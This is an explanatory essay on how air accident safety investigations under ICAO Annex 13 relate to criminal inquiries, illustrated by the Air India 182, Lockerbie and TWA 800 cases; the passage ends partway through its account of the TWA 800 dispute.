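# How accident investigation bodies handle suspected deliberate acts

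## The safety investigation and the criminal inquiry after an air crash

When an airliner crashes, specialist investigators carry out a safety investigation, which tries to find out what happened. Its sole objective is to prevent accidents, and it does not apportion blame or liability. If somebody may have brought the aircraft down on purpose, with a bomb, a missile or the aircraft's own controls, a criminal inquiry usually starts as well. Police, prosecutors or an investigating judge then try to establish whether anyone committed a crime and, if so, who. Both groups want the same wreckage, recordings and witnesses, often in the same week, but for different purposes.

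International rules cover the safety investigation in some detail. They are based on the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944. Under that treaty, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, adopts annexes on parts of civil flying. The one on accidents, ICAO's *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), is now in its thirteenth edition and contains Standards, which use the verb "shall", and Recommended Practices, which use "should". Standards bind states, though not absolutely. A state that finds a Standard impracticable, or thinks a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). No comparable code governs the criminal inquiry, which follows the law of whichever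 country opens it.

### Why safety investigators renounce blame

Suppose a mechanic left a bolt loose on an aircraft that later crashed. If a prosecutor can read her statement to the safety investigators at her trial, a sensible lawyer will tell her not to make one. The investigators may then never learn that the maintenance manual was confusing or that the night shift was two people short, and other mechanics will keep making the same mistake. Similarly, a manufacturer has less reason to volunteer an embarrassing test result if the victims' lawyers will have it the following month.

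In a note to the Annex's rules on records, ICAO warns that if information from an investigation is used for purposes other than safety, people may stop disclosing it openly to investigators, which would seriously affect aviation safety. ICAO's *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* gives the same aim for protecting records, which is to safeguard investigators' continued access to essential information. These predictions about how people will behave are plausible, since anyone facing prosecution has an obvious reason to keep quiet, but the Annex does not include any measurement of how much the protection increases candour.

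The argument for protection applies less clearly to a deliberate act. The person who did it is often dead, and if he is alive, knowing that a report will not blame him is unlikely to make him frank. But other people hold much of the relevant knowledge, such as colleagues who noticed odd behaviour, a doctor who renewed a medical certificate, or managers who ignored a complaint. They have as much to lose as the mechanic. The case for protection therefore still applies when a crime is suspected, but it is narrower because it depends on these other people.

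An article by the Flight Safety Foundation, which campaigns for the protection of safety information, quotes a speaker, Quinn, as saying that the aviation industry will not have immunity from criminal law, "nor should we". Quinn thinks prosecution can benefit safety when an investigation uncovers wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

A criminal inquiry must control custody of the evidence so that the prosecutor can show a court that a recorder or metal fragment came from the crash site and that nobody altered it on the way. A safety investigator who saws through a part to look for a fatigue crack may learn what he needs but spoil the part as evidence. For the most serious offences, the prosecutor must also prove that the accused meant to do harm, or at least knew of the danger and went ahead. A safety investigator can often make a useful recommendation without establishing what anyone intended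 or knew.

### Why a deliberate crash still counts as an accident

In ordinary English an accident is something that nobody intended, which suggests that a deliberate crash lies outside Annex 13 altogether. The definition does not work that way. For a crewed aircraft, ICAO counts as an accident an occurrence that takes place between the time anyone boards with the intention of flight and the time everyone has left, provided that it meets at least one of these conditions:

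- a person dies or suffers serious injury from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it, or from jet blast;
- the aircraft suffers damage or structural failure that impairs its strength, performance or flight characteristics and would normally require major repair;
- the aircraft is missing or completely inaccessible.

Only the condition on injuries has an exception related to intent. It excludes injuries from natural causes and injuries that people inflict on themselves or on others. One passenger stabbing another on an otherwise normal flight is therefore not an accident under the Annex. The condition on damage also has exceptions, for such things as a single failed engine, a tyre or a small dent in the skin, but none depends on why the damage occurred. A pilot who flies an airliner into a hillside destroys it, as does a bomb in the hold. Both events are therefore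 accidents, even on a reading that excludes every death on board as self-inflicted or the work of another person. An aircraft that vanishes also qualifies once the official search has ended without locating the wreckage.

A government cannot use the definition of an accident to argue that a crash stopped being one when it began to look like a crime, so its duties under the Annex continue.

### What Annex 13 requires, from the first day to the final report

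Paragraph 3.1 makes prevention the sole objective of the investigation and adds that its purpose is not to apportion blame or liability. Similarly, ICAO defines "causes" to include actions, omissions, events and conditions, but specifies that identifying a cause does not imply assigning fault. An investigator may therefore write that a pilot's action led to the crash. It is less clear whether the investigator may also write that the pilot intended the crash, though 3.1 does not expressly forbid it.

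The State of Occurrence, the country in whose territory the accident happened, is responsible for the investigation (5.1). It may delegate all or part of the work to another state or a regional investigation body. If nobody can definitely place the accident in any state's territory, as with many losses over the high seas, the State of Registry, the country where the aircraft is registered, leads the investigation (5.3). Each state must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator and anyone else who could interfere. The authority appoints an investigator-in-charge to run the investigation.

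The states of registry, of the operator, of design and of manufacture may each appoint an official, called an accredited representative, to take part in an investigation led by another country. These representatives may examine the wreckage, attend the read-out of recordings and join the deliberations on causes. A country whose citizens died may send an expert, whose rights are limited to visiting the site, seeing the facts that the leading state has approved for release, and receiving the final report.

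Under paragraph 5.4.1, the safety investigation must be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame or liability. According to an accompanying ICAO note, different experts conduct the two processes but will probably have to coordinate at the accident site and in gathering facts. The separation is therefore modest, because the two inquiries share much of their evidence but interpret it separately. Paragraph 5.4.3 obliges the state to give safety investigators unrestricted access to all evidential material without delay. Only a Recommended Practice (5.4.4) covers the related risk that court proceedings will delay the investigators. In it, ICAO asks for cooperation between the two sides through legislation, protocols or agreements. France has one such arrangement, the "BEA-Justice Agreement", which appears in the collection of legal texts that its investigation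 authority, the BEA (2024), compiles for its staff.

The coordination rule (5.10) is mostly about perishable evidence, such as victims' bodies and the contents of flight recorders. Under ICAO's notes to the rule, a court official can carry the recordings to the laboratory in person, and an official can travel with the wreckage and be present whenever an examiner has to alter its condition. This allows engineers to run their tests while the prosecutor keeps an unbroken chain of custody.

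### The duty to report suspected unlawful interference

Paragraph 5.11 is the only one in the Annex written for suspected deliberate acts. If investigators learn or suspect that an act of unlawful interference was involved, the investigator-in-charge must immediately ensure that the aviation security authorities of the states concerned are informed. "Unlawful interference" is aviation law's term for acts, or attempted acts, that endanger civil aviation. ICAO's examples include hijacking, destroying an aircraft in service, bringing a weapon or hazardous device aboard for criminal purposes, and using an aircraft to cause death or serious injury. The last example, as worded, seems to cover a pilot who crashes his own aircraft to kill the people in it.

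According to ICAO's training slides *Informs acts of unlawful interference*, investigators do not need to be absolutely sure that interference occurred before sending a warning, and the interference need not be connected with the accident. The slides give an example procedure for a fictional country, Coronaland. The investigator-in-charge has one hour to assess the suspected act, and each of the next four steps, from the chief investigator's decision to the dispatch of the letter, has a limit of thirty minutes, so the warning goes out within three hours.

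Provision 5.11 requires only a notification. It does not require the safety investigators to stop, hand over their files or place themselves under the police. The authority should instead continue its investigation in parallel with any judicial one and complete a final report, according to a passage from an ICAO manual reproduced in the same slides.

That passage is guidance, however, not a Standard. Paragraph 5.4 of the Annex also lets the authority decide how far to investigate based on the safety lessons it expects to learn, so an authority that expects a bombing to teach it little about aircraft could do very little and still claim to comply. National law may also give the criminal inquiry priority. In the United States, the safety agency yields priority to the FBI when the Attorney General determines that a crash may have been an intentional criminal act. The law firm DAC Beachcroft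 finds that cases involving national security or suspected hostile acts make up a disproportionate share of the investigations that never end in a full public report. When ICAO adopted a further amendment in March 2026, which will apply from November 2028, it acknowledged that states had terminated some investigations or transferred them entirely to other organizations.

### Protected records and the draft report

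Paragraph 5.12 lists the records that a state must not release for purposes other than investigation. They include cockpit voice recordings and their transcripts, statements to investigators, medical and private information, air traffic control recordings, the investigators' analysis and opinions, and the draft report. Raw measurements from the flight data recorder are not on the list, although the investigators' analysis of them is. The authority may not publicly name the people involved, and states must keep all cockpit audio from the public. The final report may draw on a protected record only where it is relevant to the analysis.

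Prosecutors can still obtain these records if disclosure passes what ICAO calls a balancing test. Each state designates a competent authority to apply the test, which in criminal cases may be a court. The authority must first establish that the proceedings cannot determine a material fact without the record. It then weighs the benefit of disclosure against the likely harm to this and future investigations. One factor it must consider is whether the record reasonably indicates gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent. ICAO does not say which way that factor should tip the balance, but it presumably favours disclosure, which would make the protection weakest when someone may have acted deliberately.

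Before publication, the leading state sends its draft to the other states formally taking part in the investigation (6.3). They have thirty days to comment, or sixty if they ask for more time. The leading state must either amend the draft to include the substance of a comment or, if the commenting state prefers, append the comment to the report. Appended comments may deal only with specific technical points on which the states could not agree. The published report can therefore contain two governments' incompatible accounts of the same crash. IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, gives the reporting timetable: a preliminary report within thirty days for accidents that attract heightened public attention, a final report within twelve months if possible, and otherwise an interim statement on every anniversary.

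### How the rules accumulated

ICAO first adopted the Annex in 1951, and most of the provisions that matter for suspected deliberate acts came later. The table shows when the ICAO Council adopted them.

| Adopted | Amendment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5 | Objective of an investigation; privileged status for certain records; duty to inform aviation security authorities |
| 1978 | 6 | Coordination between the investigator-in-charge and judicial authorities |
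| 1994 | 9 | Separation of the investigation from proceedings on blame or liability |
| 2010 | 13 | Stronger separation rule; recommendation that judicial proceedings should not impede investigators; no disclosure of names |
| 2016 | 15 | Independent investigation authority; cooperation with judicial authorities; new appendix on protecting records |
| 2018 | 16 | Access to evidence raised from a recommendation to a Standard |
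| 2024 | 19 | New provisions on releasing information and on publishing and consulting on final reports |

The duty to alert the security authorities is almost twenty years older than the rule that keeps the two inquiries separate. Investigators of the airliner bombings of the 1980s therefore had an international instruction to bring in the security services, but no international rule on how to keep their inquiry separate from the prosecution that followed.

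ICAO's *Manual on Accident and Incident Investigation Policies and Procedures* (2011) reproduces the 2010 text of the rule on access, in which a single recommendation covered both unrestricted access to evidence and freedom from obstruction by judicial proceedings. ICAO later split the two, making access an obligation but leaving freedom from obstruction as something that states "should" ensure.

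### The two recorders

Much of the evidence in these cases comes from two recorders, which the press calls black boxes. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, control positions and switch settings. The cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds, including warnings, the click of a switch, a door and sometimes breathing. Under paragraph 5.7, the leading state must have both recorders read out without delay, and should use another country's laboratory if it has no suitable one of its own.

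The flight data recorder and cockpit voice recorder both have limits as evidence of intent. The data recorder can show that a switch moved, but not who moved it. The voice recorder runs in a loop, and older models kept only the last thirty minutes. Both need electrical power, so a fault, an explosion or a person pulling a circuit breaker can stop them, and the loss of recording alone does not show which of these happened.

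### Action, deliberateness and motive

Suppose a cargo aircraft with two pilots dives into a lake at night. The data recorder shows that the control columns went fully forward and stayed there for forty seconds while both engines ran normally. The aircraft's two columns are linked, so the data does not show who was pushing. The voice recording includes the first officer shouting at the captain to let go.

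The question of action is what was done and by whom. Here the two recordings together suggest that the captain held the column forward. The question of deliberateness is whether he intended to crash, not just to move the column. He may have had a seizure and slumped over it. He may have believed that the wings were losing lift and pushed the nose down to save the aircraft, which is the correct response to lost lift. Or he may have meant to destroy the aircraft. The data trace could look much the same in all of these cases, so investigators also have to examine the autopsy, the cockpit sounds and tests in a simulator. The question of motive is why he would have wanted to crash. The evidence for that lies mostly outside the aircraft, in his bank statements, medical history and messages, which the police are usually better placed to obtain.

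The two inquiries need different answers. A safety investigator needs to establish what was done, and has good reason to ask whether it was deliberate, because training can remedy a mistaken reaction but not a pilot's suicidal intent. Motive matters to the investigator mainly where it bears on prevention, for instance if a doctor knew of a pilot's illness and had no way to report it. A prosecutor must prove both the action and the mental state. The law seldom requires proof of motive as well, though a court may hesitate to convict without it.

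Evidence on one question is also a poor substitute for evidence on another. If the police find that the captain was deeply in debt, they have learned nothing about who held the column. Finding that he was contented and had no troubles would make the seizure somewhat more likely, but would not rule out that he meant to crash.

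## Pan Am 103 and the handover from technical investigators to the police

Pan Am Flight 103 broke up over the Scottish town of Lockerbie on the evening of 21 December 1988, killing all 259 people on board and 11 residents of the town. A week later the authorities announced that they had found evidence of high explosive, which turned a technical question into a murder inquiry. This happened quickly largely because the aircraft fell on land. Three years earlier, after a similar loss over deep water, investigators had struggled to prove that there was a bomb.

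### Air India 182

On 23 June 1985 Air India Flight 182, a Boeing 747 flying from Montreal to London, disappeared from radar off the Irish coast. All 329 people on board died. Most of the aircraft sank almost 7,000 feet. According to the judgment in the later criminal case, *R. v. Malik and Bagri* (Supreme Court of British Columbia, 2005), investigators observed 465 pieces on the sea floor, identified 159 of them and raised 21, about 5% of the aircraft. They had no bomb components or chemical residues to examine.

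Experts also disagreed about the recorders. Western investigators described a quarter of a second of muffled noise on the cockpit voice recorder, with a sharp bang lasting a fortieth of a second, according to *Mystery of moments that cost 329 lives*, a newspaper report of August 1985. Justice Kirpal, the judge leading the Indian inquiry, said that he had listened to the recording and heard no such bang. A British investigator, Raymond Davis, told the inquiry that he had found no evidence of a bomb, only of a "rapid decompression", as The Press reported in *'No bomb'* (1986). A bomb that holes the fuselage and a cargo door that gives way both cause rapid decompression.

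The Canadian Aviation Safety Board concluded in January 1986 that an explosion in the forward cargo compartment had probably started the break-up. In the findings reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database, the board called its evidence "not conclusive" but said it supported no other conclusion. A month later, Kirpal concluded more firmly that a bomb originating in Canada had brought the aircraft down, according to Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness Canada's *Reports and links*. Some of the best evidence came from outside the aircraft. Two passengers had each checked in a suitcase at Vancouver and then failed to board. One of the suitcases was carried on a flight to Narita airport in Japan, where a bomb exploded as handlers unloaded that flight, 54 minutes before controllers' last contact with Flight 182.

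The board's caution was justified, because it had probably placed the explosion at the wrong end of the aircraft. Police salvaged more wreckage in 1989 and 1991, and by the time of the trial the prosecution and defence experts all agreed that the bomb had been on the left side of the rear hold. They disagreed only about its exact location, by roughly five feet. Much of the 14 days of expert evidence dealt with this difference, because one location held the suitcase from Vancouver and the other held luggage from Toronto. If the defence had raised a reasonable doubt about the location, the case against the two accused would have largely collapsed. The judge accepted the prosecution's location beyond reasonable doubt, but he acquitted both men because he did not believe the main witnesses who connected them with the plot.

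### The first week at Lockerbie

In *An Air Accident Investigator’s Lockerbie Christmas*, Robinson recalls that at about 8:10 pm on the night of the crash, a duty co-ordinator rang an investigator from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) to say that a Boeing 747 had vanished from radar. Ten AAIB investigators reached Lockerbie at 1:30 am.

The best account of the handover is in Smart's *The Lockerbie Investigation* (1997), written when he was the AAIB's chief inspector. He writes that the police and the AAIB considered two explanations from the start: sabotage, which the police would investigate as a crime, and structural failure, for which the AAIB would lead the investigation under the civil aviation regulations. Both organisations protected the evidence before they knew the cause, and the teams recovering bodies tried to preserve what both inquiries would need.

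On 26 December searchers recovered a small piece of a baggage container, marked by a nearby detonation, from open country east of Lockerbie. Forensic scientists confirmed this over the next day, and a press release announced the finding on 28 December. The AAIB then decided that its work needed "clear boundaries" to avoid conflicting with the criminal investigation. It would determine where in the aircraft the device had been, how the structure had broken up, and what might protect other aircraft against explosives, while the police would find out who was responsible.

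A physical finding, confirmed by a laboratory, triggered the handover. The AAIB itself set the boundary between its work and that of the police, since ICAO had not yet adopted its separation rule. Smart wrote nearly nine years after the event and on behalf of his own organisation, so he may have played down some friction. His dates do fit the AAIB's official report, which places the discovery of the explosive evidence "within a few days" of the crash.

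The AAIB stayed after the police took over, so "handover" is also a slightly misleading word. The site was too large for either side to manage alone. Wreckage lay across 840 square miles, and about 2,000 people were working there at the peak. The police led the search for bodies with military help, and the Royal Air Force photographed the ground from the air and carried the debris to an army depot at Longtown, about 20 miles away. Scientists at the Royal Armaments Research and Development Establishment (RARDE), a government laboratory, examined anything that looked like blast damage. The AAIB identified the aircraft parts and laid them out. One of its inspectors, who was rebuilding a container, noticed something trapped in the folds of a buckled piece of container skin. RARDE identified it as part of a radio-cassette player that somebody had fitted with an explosive device, and it became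 an important piece of evidence in a murder trial.

### How the wreckage located the device

The AAIB published its findings as report 2/90, *Report on the accident to Boeing 747-121, N739PA at Lockerbie, Dumfriesshire, Scotland* (Charles, 1990), signed by one of its inspectors. Here too, the recorders alone would not have been enough to establish an explosion. The flight data recorder showed a normal flight and then stopped at 19:02:50. The cockpit voice recorder picked up a loud sound at the same moment and lost power almost at once. Charles thought the sound was more likely the structure breaking up than the explosion itself, and included in the findings that the recorders gave no positive evidence of an explosion.

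The wreckage trail was far more informative. The aircraft was flying north-west while a westerly wind blew at up to 115 knots, so a light fragment thrown from it soon lost its forward speed and drifted east. Pieces released at the same instant came down along one line, with the heavier ones near Lockerbie and the lighter ones many kilometres away. Pieces released a second later came down along a parallel line further up the flight path. The team plotted 11 items that carried explosive damage or came from the structure right beside it, and all of them lay within 500 metres of a single line. The team then extended this line back to the aircraft's radar track. The two crossed where the aircraft had been when the voice recorder picked up the loud sound, within the margin of error of about 525 metres. The blast-damaged pieces had been the first to leave the aircraft as it broke up.

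Investigators used the same method to time the break-up. The aircraft was covering about 223 metres a second, so a piece that fell 600 metres beyond the first line had come off about 2.7 seconds later. By then, too little structure remained to hold the nose on, and the AAIB concluded that the whole forward fuselage had separated within two to three seconds.

At Longtown, investigators laid out about 90% of the hull flat on the floor. They looked for corrosion and metal fatigue but found nothing that could explain the break-up. The only fatigue crack was less than three inches long and far from the critical damage. On the lower left side of the forward hold, however, a small patch of skin had shattered. The metal around it was pitted and sooty on the inside, as if hit by a very large shotgun at close range, and beyond that the skin had torn in a star shape and curled outwards. Laboratory analysis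 confirmed explosive residues in the soot. The team then rebuilt 65 feet of the fuselage in three dimensions at the AAIB's base in Farnborough, where they could trace the tears away from the hole, which measured about 17 feet by 5.

The team also used the size of the shattered patch to estimate how far the explosion was from the aircraft's skin. When a blast wave reflects off the skin, it combines with the wave still arriving. For fairly small charges, this limits the size of the shattered area regardless of the charge's strength. The team calculated that an explosion about 25 inches from the skin would shatter an area 18 to 20 inches across, which was close to the patch they had found.

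Baggage containers from the rear hold had mostly landed in the town, crushed and muddy, while those from the forward hold had torn into larger pieces and scattered along the southern trail. In an appendix to its report, *Baggage container examination, reconstruction and relationship to the aircraft structure*, the AAIB describes fixing the suspicious pieces to wooden frames. Only two containers had blast damage, a metal one and the fibreglass one behind it. The team identified about 85% of the metal container, number AVE 4041 PA. Its floor had buckled and blackened in the rear outer corner, and escaping hot gas had punched a hole about eight inches square in the fibreglass container. According to Pan Am's loading records, the metal container was at the same place in the hold as the damaged skin. RARDE found that the container pieces showed conclusive evidence of a "high performance plastic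 explosive".

These lines of evidence are largely independent. Even if the chemical evidence were unreliable, the shattered skin, the damaged containers and the wind-blown debris would still point to the same corner of the hold.

### What safety work remained

The AAIB's formal statement of cause is a single sentence that attributes the break-up to "the detonation of an improvised explosive device located in a baggage container" and gives the container's position in the hold. It doesn't mention any person, suitcase or airport. Charles states that a separate investigation was dealing with the airport security and criminal aspects. The safety investigation lost little by leaving these out. A home-made bomb in the baggage is enough to show that somebody acted deliberately, so the AAIB never had to assess anyone's state of mind, and it was up to the police to establish who was responsible and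 why.

There were still five safety recommendations to make, four of them about recorders:

- Manufacturers of recorders that hold data briefly in a temporary memory should consider making that memory survive a loss of power.
- Regulators should reconsider whether to allow temporary memory that does not survive one.
- Regulators should consider requiring a back-up power supply of up to a minute for the cockpit voice recorder.
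- The British government should fund a study of how to record the violent pressure changes that an explosion produces.
- Regulators and manufacturers should study how to make aircraft withstand explosions better.

Several of the AAIB's recommendations after Lockerbie make most sense with Air India 182 in mind. Some recorders of the time could lose the last 1.2 seconds of data. This hardly mattered at Lockerbie, because the physical evidence of a bomb was found on land. Charles points out that if the aircraft had been over the sea, searchers would very probably never have recovered the few small pieces with explosive damage, but they would probably have found the recorders, which carry underwater beacons. The last few milliseconds of data might then have been vital. The recommended pressure study also had its origin in Air India 182, after which the AAIB informally asked RARDE how a recorder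 might distinguish a bomb, which raises cabin pressure sharply, from a structural failure, which lowers it. The government agreed to fund that work after Lockerbie.

Christopher Peel, a metallurgist who had worked on Lockerbie, took a leading part in the research programme on protecting aircraft, which carried out more than 200 explosive tests, some on complete pressurised aircraft. He later drew on those tests as the prosecution's expert in the Air India trial. The Supreme Court of British Columbia preferred his opinion to that of Edward Trimble, a former AAIB principal inspector who appeared for the defence. The judge regarded Trimble as a highly experienced accident investigator but thought Peel knew more about what explosions do to metal.

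### From the deaths inquiry to Camp Zeist

The first court proceedings were a fatal accident inquiry. In Scotland, a judge called a sheriff holds these inquiries into certain deaths, including deaths at work, to establish when, where and why they happened and what precautions might have prevented them. *Fatal accident inquiry*, the sheriff's determination, recorded that the crew had died of multiple injuries at about 19:05 in the course of their employment. The sheriff could also examine airport security, which the AAIB had not done, and he criticised how Pan Am screened bags transferred from other airlines. But he could not convict anyone, and Scots law prevented later courts from relying on his conclusions.

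In November 1991 Scottish and American prosecutors charged two Libyans, Abdelbaset al-Megrahi and Lamin Khalifa Fhimah. Libya refused to surrender them until 1999, when the governments agreed on a Scottish court sitting at Camp Zeist, a former air base in the Netherlands. Three judges began hearing the case, without a jury, in May 2000. In January 2001 they convicted Megrahi of murder and acquitted Fhimah.

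The prosecutors had to link the damaged container to Megrahi beyond reasonable doubt. They argued that the radio-cassette player had been in a brown suitcase with clothes from a particular shop in Malta, that Megrahi had bought those clothes, and that the suitcase had travelled unaccompanied from Malta to Frankfurt and on to London. They also had to show that he was knowingly part of a plan to destroy an aircraft. The AAIB's conclusions did not depend on any of these claims.

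The AAIB inferred from the damage to the baggage container that the bag with the bomb lay close to the container floor but not directly on it, because something, presumably another piece of luggage, had shielded the floor from the blast. This helped engineers explain the shape of the damage, but in court it also bore on where the bomb had entered the baggage system. Staff at Heathrow had put some bags into the container before the flight from Frankfurt landed. A suitcase at the bottom would more probably have been one of those, which would have cast doubt on the route from Malta. The judges accepted the Malta route, but they acknowledged that the prosecution could not explain how the suitcase had got past security there.

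### The timer fragment

The most disputed object in the case was a fingernail-sized piece of circuit board. Police found a scorched scrap of shirt in January 1989, and in May a RARDE scientist, Thomas Hayes, extracted the fragment from its collar. Investigators later matched the fragment to a timer made by Mebo, a Swiss company that had supplied about 20 such timers to Libya. The AAIB report describes the radio-cassette player but does not mention a timer. The AAIB could establish where the bomb had exploded without knowing what had set it off, but the timer gave prosecutors an important link to Libya.

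Much of the argument at the trial was about custody of the evidence. Somebody had changed "cloth" to "debris" on the police label for the piece of shirt, and the officer concerned could not explain this satisfactorily. Hayes had also renumbered pages of his notes around the entry recording the find. The judges criticised the officer's testimony but were satisfied that the fragment had come from the shirt and that the shirt had come from the crash site. They could not completely rule out that East Germany's secret police, another Mebo customer, had owned more of the timers than the two in evidence.

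Megrahi's defenders later argued that the fragment's copper tracks were coated with pure tin, whereas those on the boards in the timers sold to Libya were coated with tin and lead. If that is right, it weakens the match considerably, though it does not show where the fragment came from. The Scottish Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the appeal court, considered the point but did not refer the case on that ground.

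### The appeals and the American case

Megrahi lost his first appeal in 2002. The commission referred his conviction back to the court in 2007, largely because of doubts about the shopkeeper's identification of him and the date he was supposed to have bought the clothes. He abandoned that appeal in 2009, shortly before the Scottish government released him because he was dying of cancer, and he died in 2012. His family brought another appeal after a second referral, and the judges rejected it in January 2021. The arguments that got furthest concerned the purchase of the clothes and evidence that the prosecution had not disclosed, not the AAIB's finding that a bomb had exploded in that container.

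The American case concerns a third Libyan, Abu Agila Masud, whom US prosecutors charged in December 2020 with building the bomb. He has been in American custody since December 2022. Jury selection was due to begin on 25 August 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Lockerbie trial pushed back again*), but a federal judge postponed the trial the day before. The reason was "newly discovered evidence" that neither side had known about until the previous Friday (Arab News, 2026, *Lockerbie families face another agonizing wait as final suspect’s trial is delayed*). The trial was still pending in late September, when the planned witness timetable took account of Ramadan (Combs, 2026, *Lockerbie bombing trial will factor in Ramadan for witness testimony*).

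## TWA 800 and the American rule on who leads

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 bound for Paris, exploded off Long Island twelve minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, began a safety investigation. The FBI suspected a bomb or a missile and began a parallel criminal inquiry. The explosion turned out not to be a crime, but the two agencies had quarrelled so badly that Congress wrote a rule on which of them leads an investigation.

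The suspicion was reasonable at first. In a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000), the record of a May 1999 hearing, Senator Strom Thurmond recalled that terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and that Ramzi Yousef was then on trial for plotting to destroy American airliners. The recorders did not help much. As at Lockerbie, the cockpit voice recorder picked up a very loud sound for a fraction of a second and then stopped, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (2000). Many people saw a fireball over the sea, and about a third of them described a streak of light rising towards it like a flare. Most of the wreckage lay on the sea floor only about 100 feet down, so this time salvage crews could bring up most of the aircraft.

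### Traces of explosive, but no blast damage

Laboratory tests found high-explosive residue on pieces of the wreckage three times. William Tobin, then the FBI's chief metallurgist, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that after each of the first two findings he examined the metal around the residue and found no sign of a bomb. The third finding was of the explosive RDX, and James Kallstrom, who headed the FBI's New York office, told Tobin excitedly that they had their proof. Tobin replied that the chemists were finding residue inside a cardboard box whose sides did not even bulge. He believed the FBI was about to announce publicly that there had been a bomb, and he warned that he would not support the announcement.

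The comparison with Lockerbie supports Tobin, because the wreckage there had both residue and shattered, pitted metal, while TWA 800's had residue without that damage. Tobin, a former Marine, knew that soldiers carry plastic explosive and easily leave traces of it, so he urged the FBI to look into the aircraft's history. The NTSB's *TWA 800 Overview* lists three possible sources of the residue: troops the aircraft had carried during the Gulf War, an exercise for explosive-sniffing dogs, and the recovery operation. The NTSB could rule out a bomb without determining which was the source, because it based that conclusion on the condition of the wreckage.

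A member of the team also told the press that a seat carried rocket-fuel residue, but further tests identified the substance as an ingredient of the seat glue, according to AIN's *TWA 800... 10 years later* (2006). Autopsies found no injuries from explosives. The reconstructed fuselage had no large hole of the kind a missile would make, and the first pieces to leave the aircraft came from the centre wing tank, a fuel tank in the fuselage between the wings.

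Tobin said that by about mid-September 1996 the bomb technicians, the metallurgists and the NTSB were nearly unanimous that the wreckage showed no bomb or missile damage. The FBI kept its inquiry open for another fourteen months. Some of that time is defensible, since part of the aircraft was still missing and what witnesses reported seeing was still unexplained, but the inquiry continued long enough to raise the question of who should have been in charge.

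### Two inquiries in one hangar

In 1996, the NTSB's investigations had legal priority over those of other federal agencies, and the statute made no exception for suspected crimes. In practice, the FBI took control of the TWA 800 investigation. According to *FBI* (1999), a Senate briefing by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), NTSB chairman Jim Hall blamed this partly on Kallstrom's strong personality and the weak personalities of the NTSB's own officials at the scene.

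The FBI ran security at the hangar in Calverton, New York, where investigators were reassembling the aircraft. It banned outside cameras at first and insisted on developing all film. Michael Marx, who headed the NTSB's materials laboratory, testified that he never received the photographs the FBI took for him in October 1996. His colleague Henry Hughes said that victims' clothing grew mould and lost its value as evidence when a refrigerated truck ran out of diesel. He said that seats went missing, and that after he complained, the FBI found some of its own agents in his hangar at three in the morning without permission. He also described seeing an agent trying to flatten a piece of wreckage with a hammer.

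These lapses would have damaged a prosecution at least as much as the safety investigation. If somebody had bombed the aircraft, defence lawyers would have used the hammer to challenge the evidence. The hearing was not neutral, however. Its chairman, Senator Charles Grassley, opened by calling the FBI's leadership a disaster, and the first witnesses came from the agency whose staff felt pushed aside. Lewis Schiliro, Kallstrom's successor, called the inquiry one of the FBI's most thorough but said the bureau had changed its policies to improve cooperation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Accused of Risking Safety in TWA 800 Case*.

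FBI officials repeatedly told Tobin that some 260 witnesses whose accounts seemed to support a bomb or missile could not all be wrong. He answered that sound travels far more slowly than light, so anyone who looked up on hearing a bang had already missed the first explosion and could well have been watching burning debris or fuel. The CIA analysed the accounts and also concluded that these witnesses had probably not seen the initial event. Senior NTSB officials complained to GAO that the FBI had withheld a CIA report ruling out a missile. The NTSB's witness group later had to work from the FBI's witness documents, so its analysis depended on what FBI agents had asked and written down.

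The most serious dispute was over a report from a third agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), whose fire investigators had worked at the site. In January 1997 they concluded that a mechanical failure in the centre wing tank had probably caused the explosion. When the ATF tried to deliver the report in March, Kallstrom refused it, then reluctantly accepted it and said he did not want the NTSB to have it. At his request, a senior Treasury official ordered the ATF to give it only to the FBI.

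Grassley said the FBI held back the report because prosecutors would have had to disclose it to any future defendant, who could have used it to argue that there had been no crime. The FBI said it believed it had forwarded the report, but that an administrative error was possible. Its officials were also more generally worried about the NTSB's "party system", in which companies such as the airline and the manufacturer take part in the investigation. They thought this created a conflict of interest and made it risky to share sensitive material.

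The NTSB did obtain an unofficial copy but could not cite it publicly. GAO found that this deprived the NTSB of an argument for faster action on fuel tanks by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The harm was limited because the NTSB had already recommended design changes in December 1996.

### An accident after all

The FBI closed its inquiry in November 1997. Rohde's *FBI Ends Probe In Crash Of Flight 800* quotes the letter in which Kallstrom told the families that the FBI had "found absolutely no evidence" of a criminal act. The NTSB then had sole responsibility for the investigation, as Lopez reported, but still did not know what had ignited the tank.

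The NTSB adopted its final report in August 2000. Its formal finding of probable cause was an explosion of flammable fuel vapour and air in the centre wing tank. On this type of 747, the air-conditioning units sit below that tank and give off heat, and two of the three had been running at the gate for about two and a half hours. The NTSB could not determine the source of ignition with certainty, but thought the most likely one was a short circuit outside the tank that let excessive voltage in through the fuel gauge wiring. Twice in the last second of the voice recording, and nowhere else in it, the captain's channel lost its usual electrical background noise, which is consistent with an electrical fault but does not prove one.

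The NTSB also criticised the design's assumption that engineers could prevent tank explosions solely by keeping out every source of ignition. This criticism was useful even though the NTSB could not be certain what had ignited the vapour, because it pointed to a second defence, making the vapour harder to ignite.

### How Congress wrote the exception

In April 1999, before the cause of the crash was settled, the NTSB asked Congress to confirm that it had priority even when someone might have destroyed an aircraft deliberately. Hall argued for this in July, in testimony printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* (2002). He accepted that a criminal inquiry needs special care with evidence, interviews and publicity, but said that without a clear rule, each compromise would depend on "circumstances and personalities".

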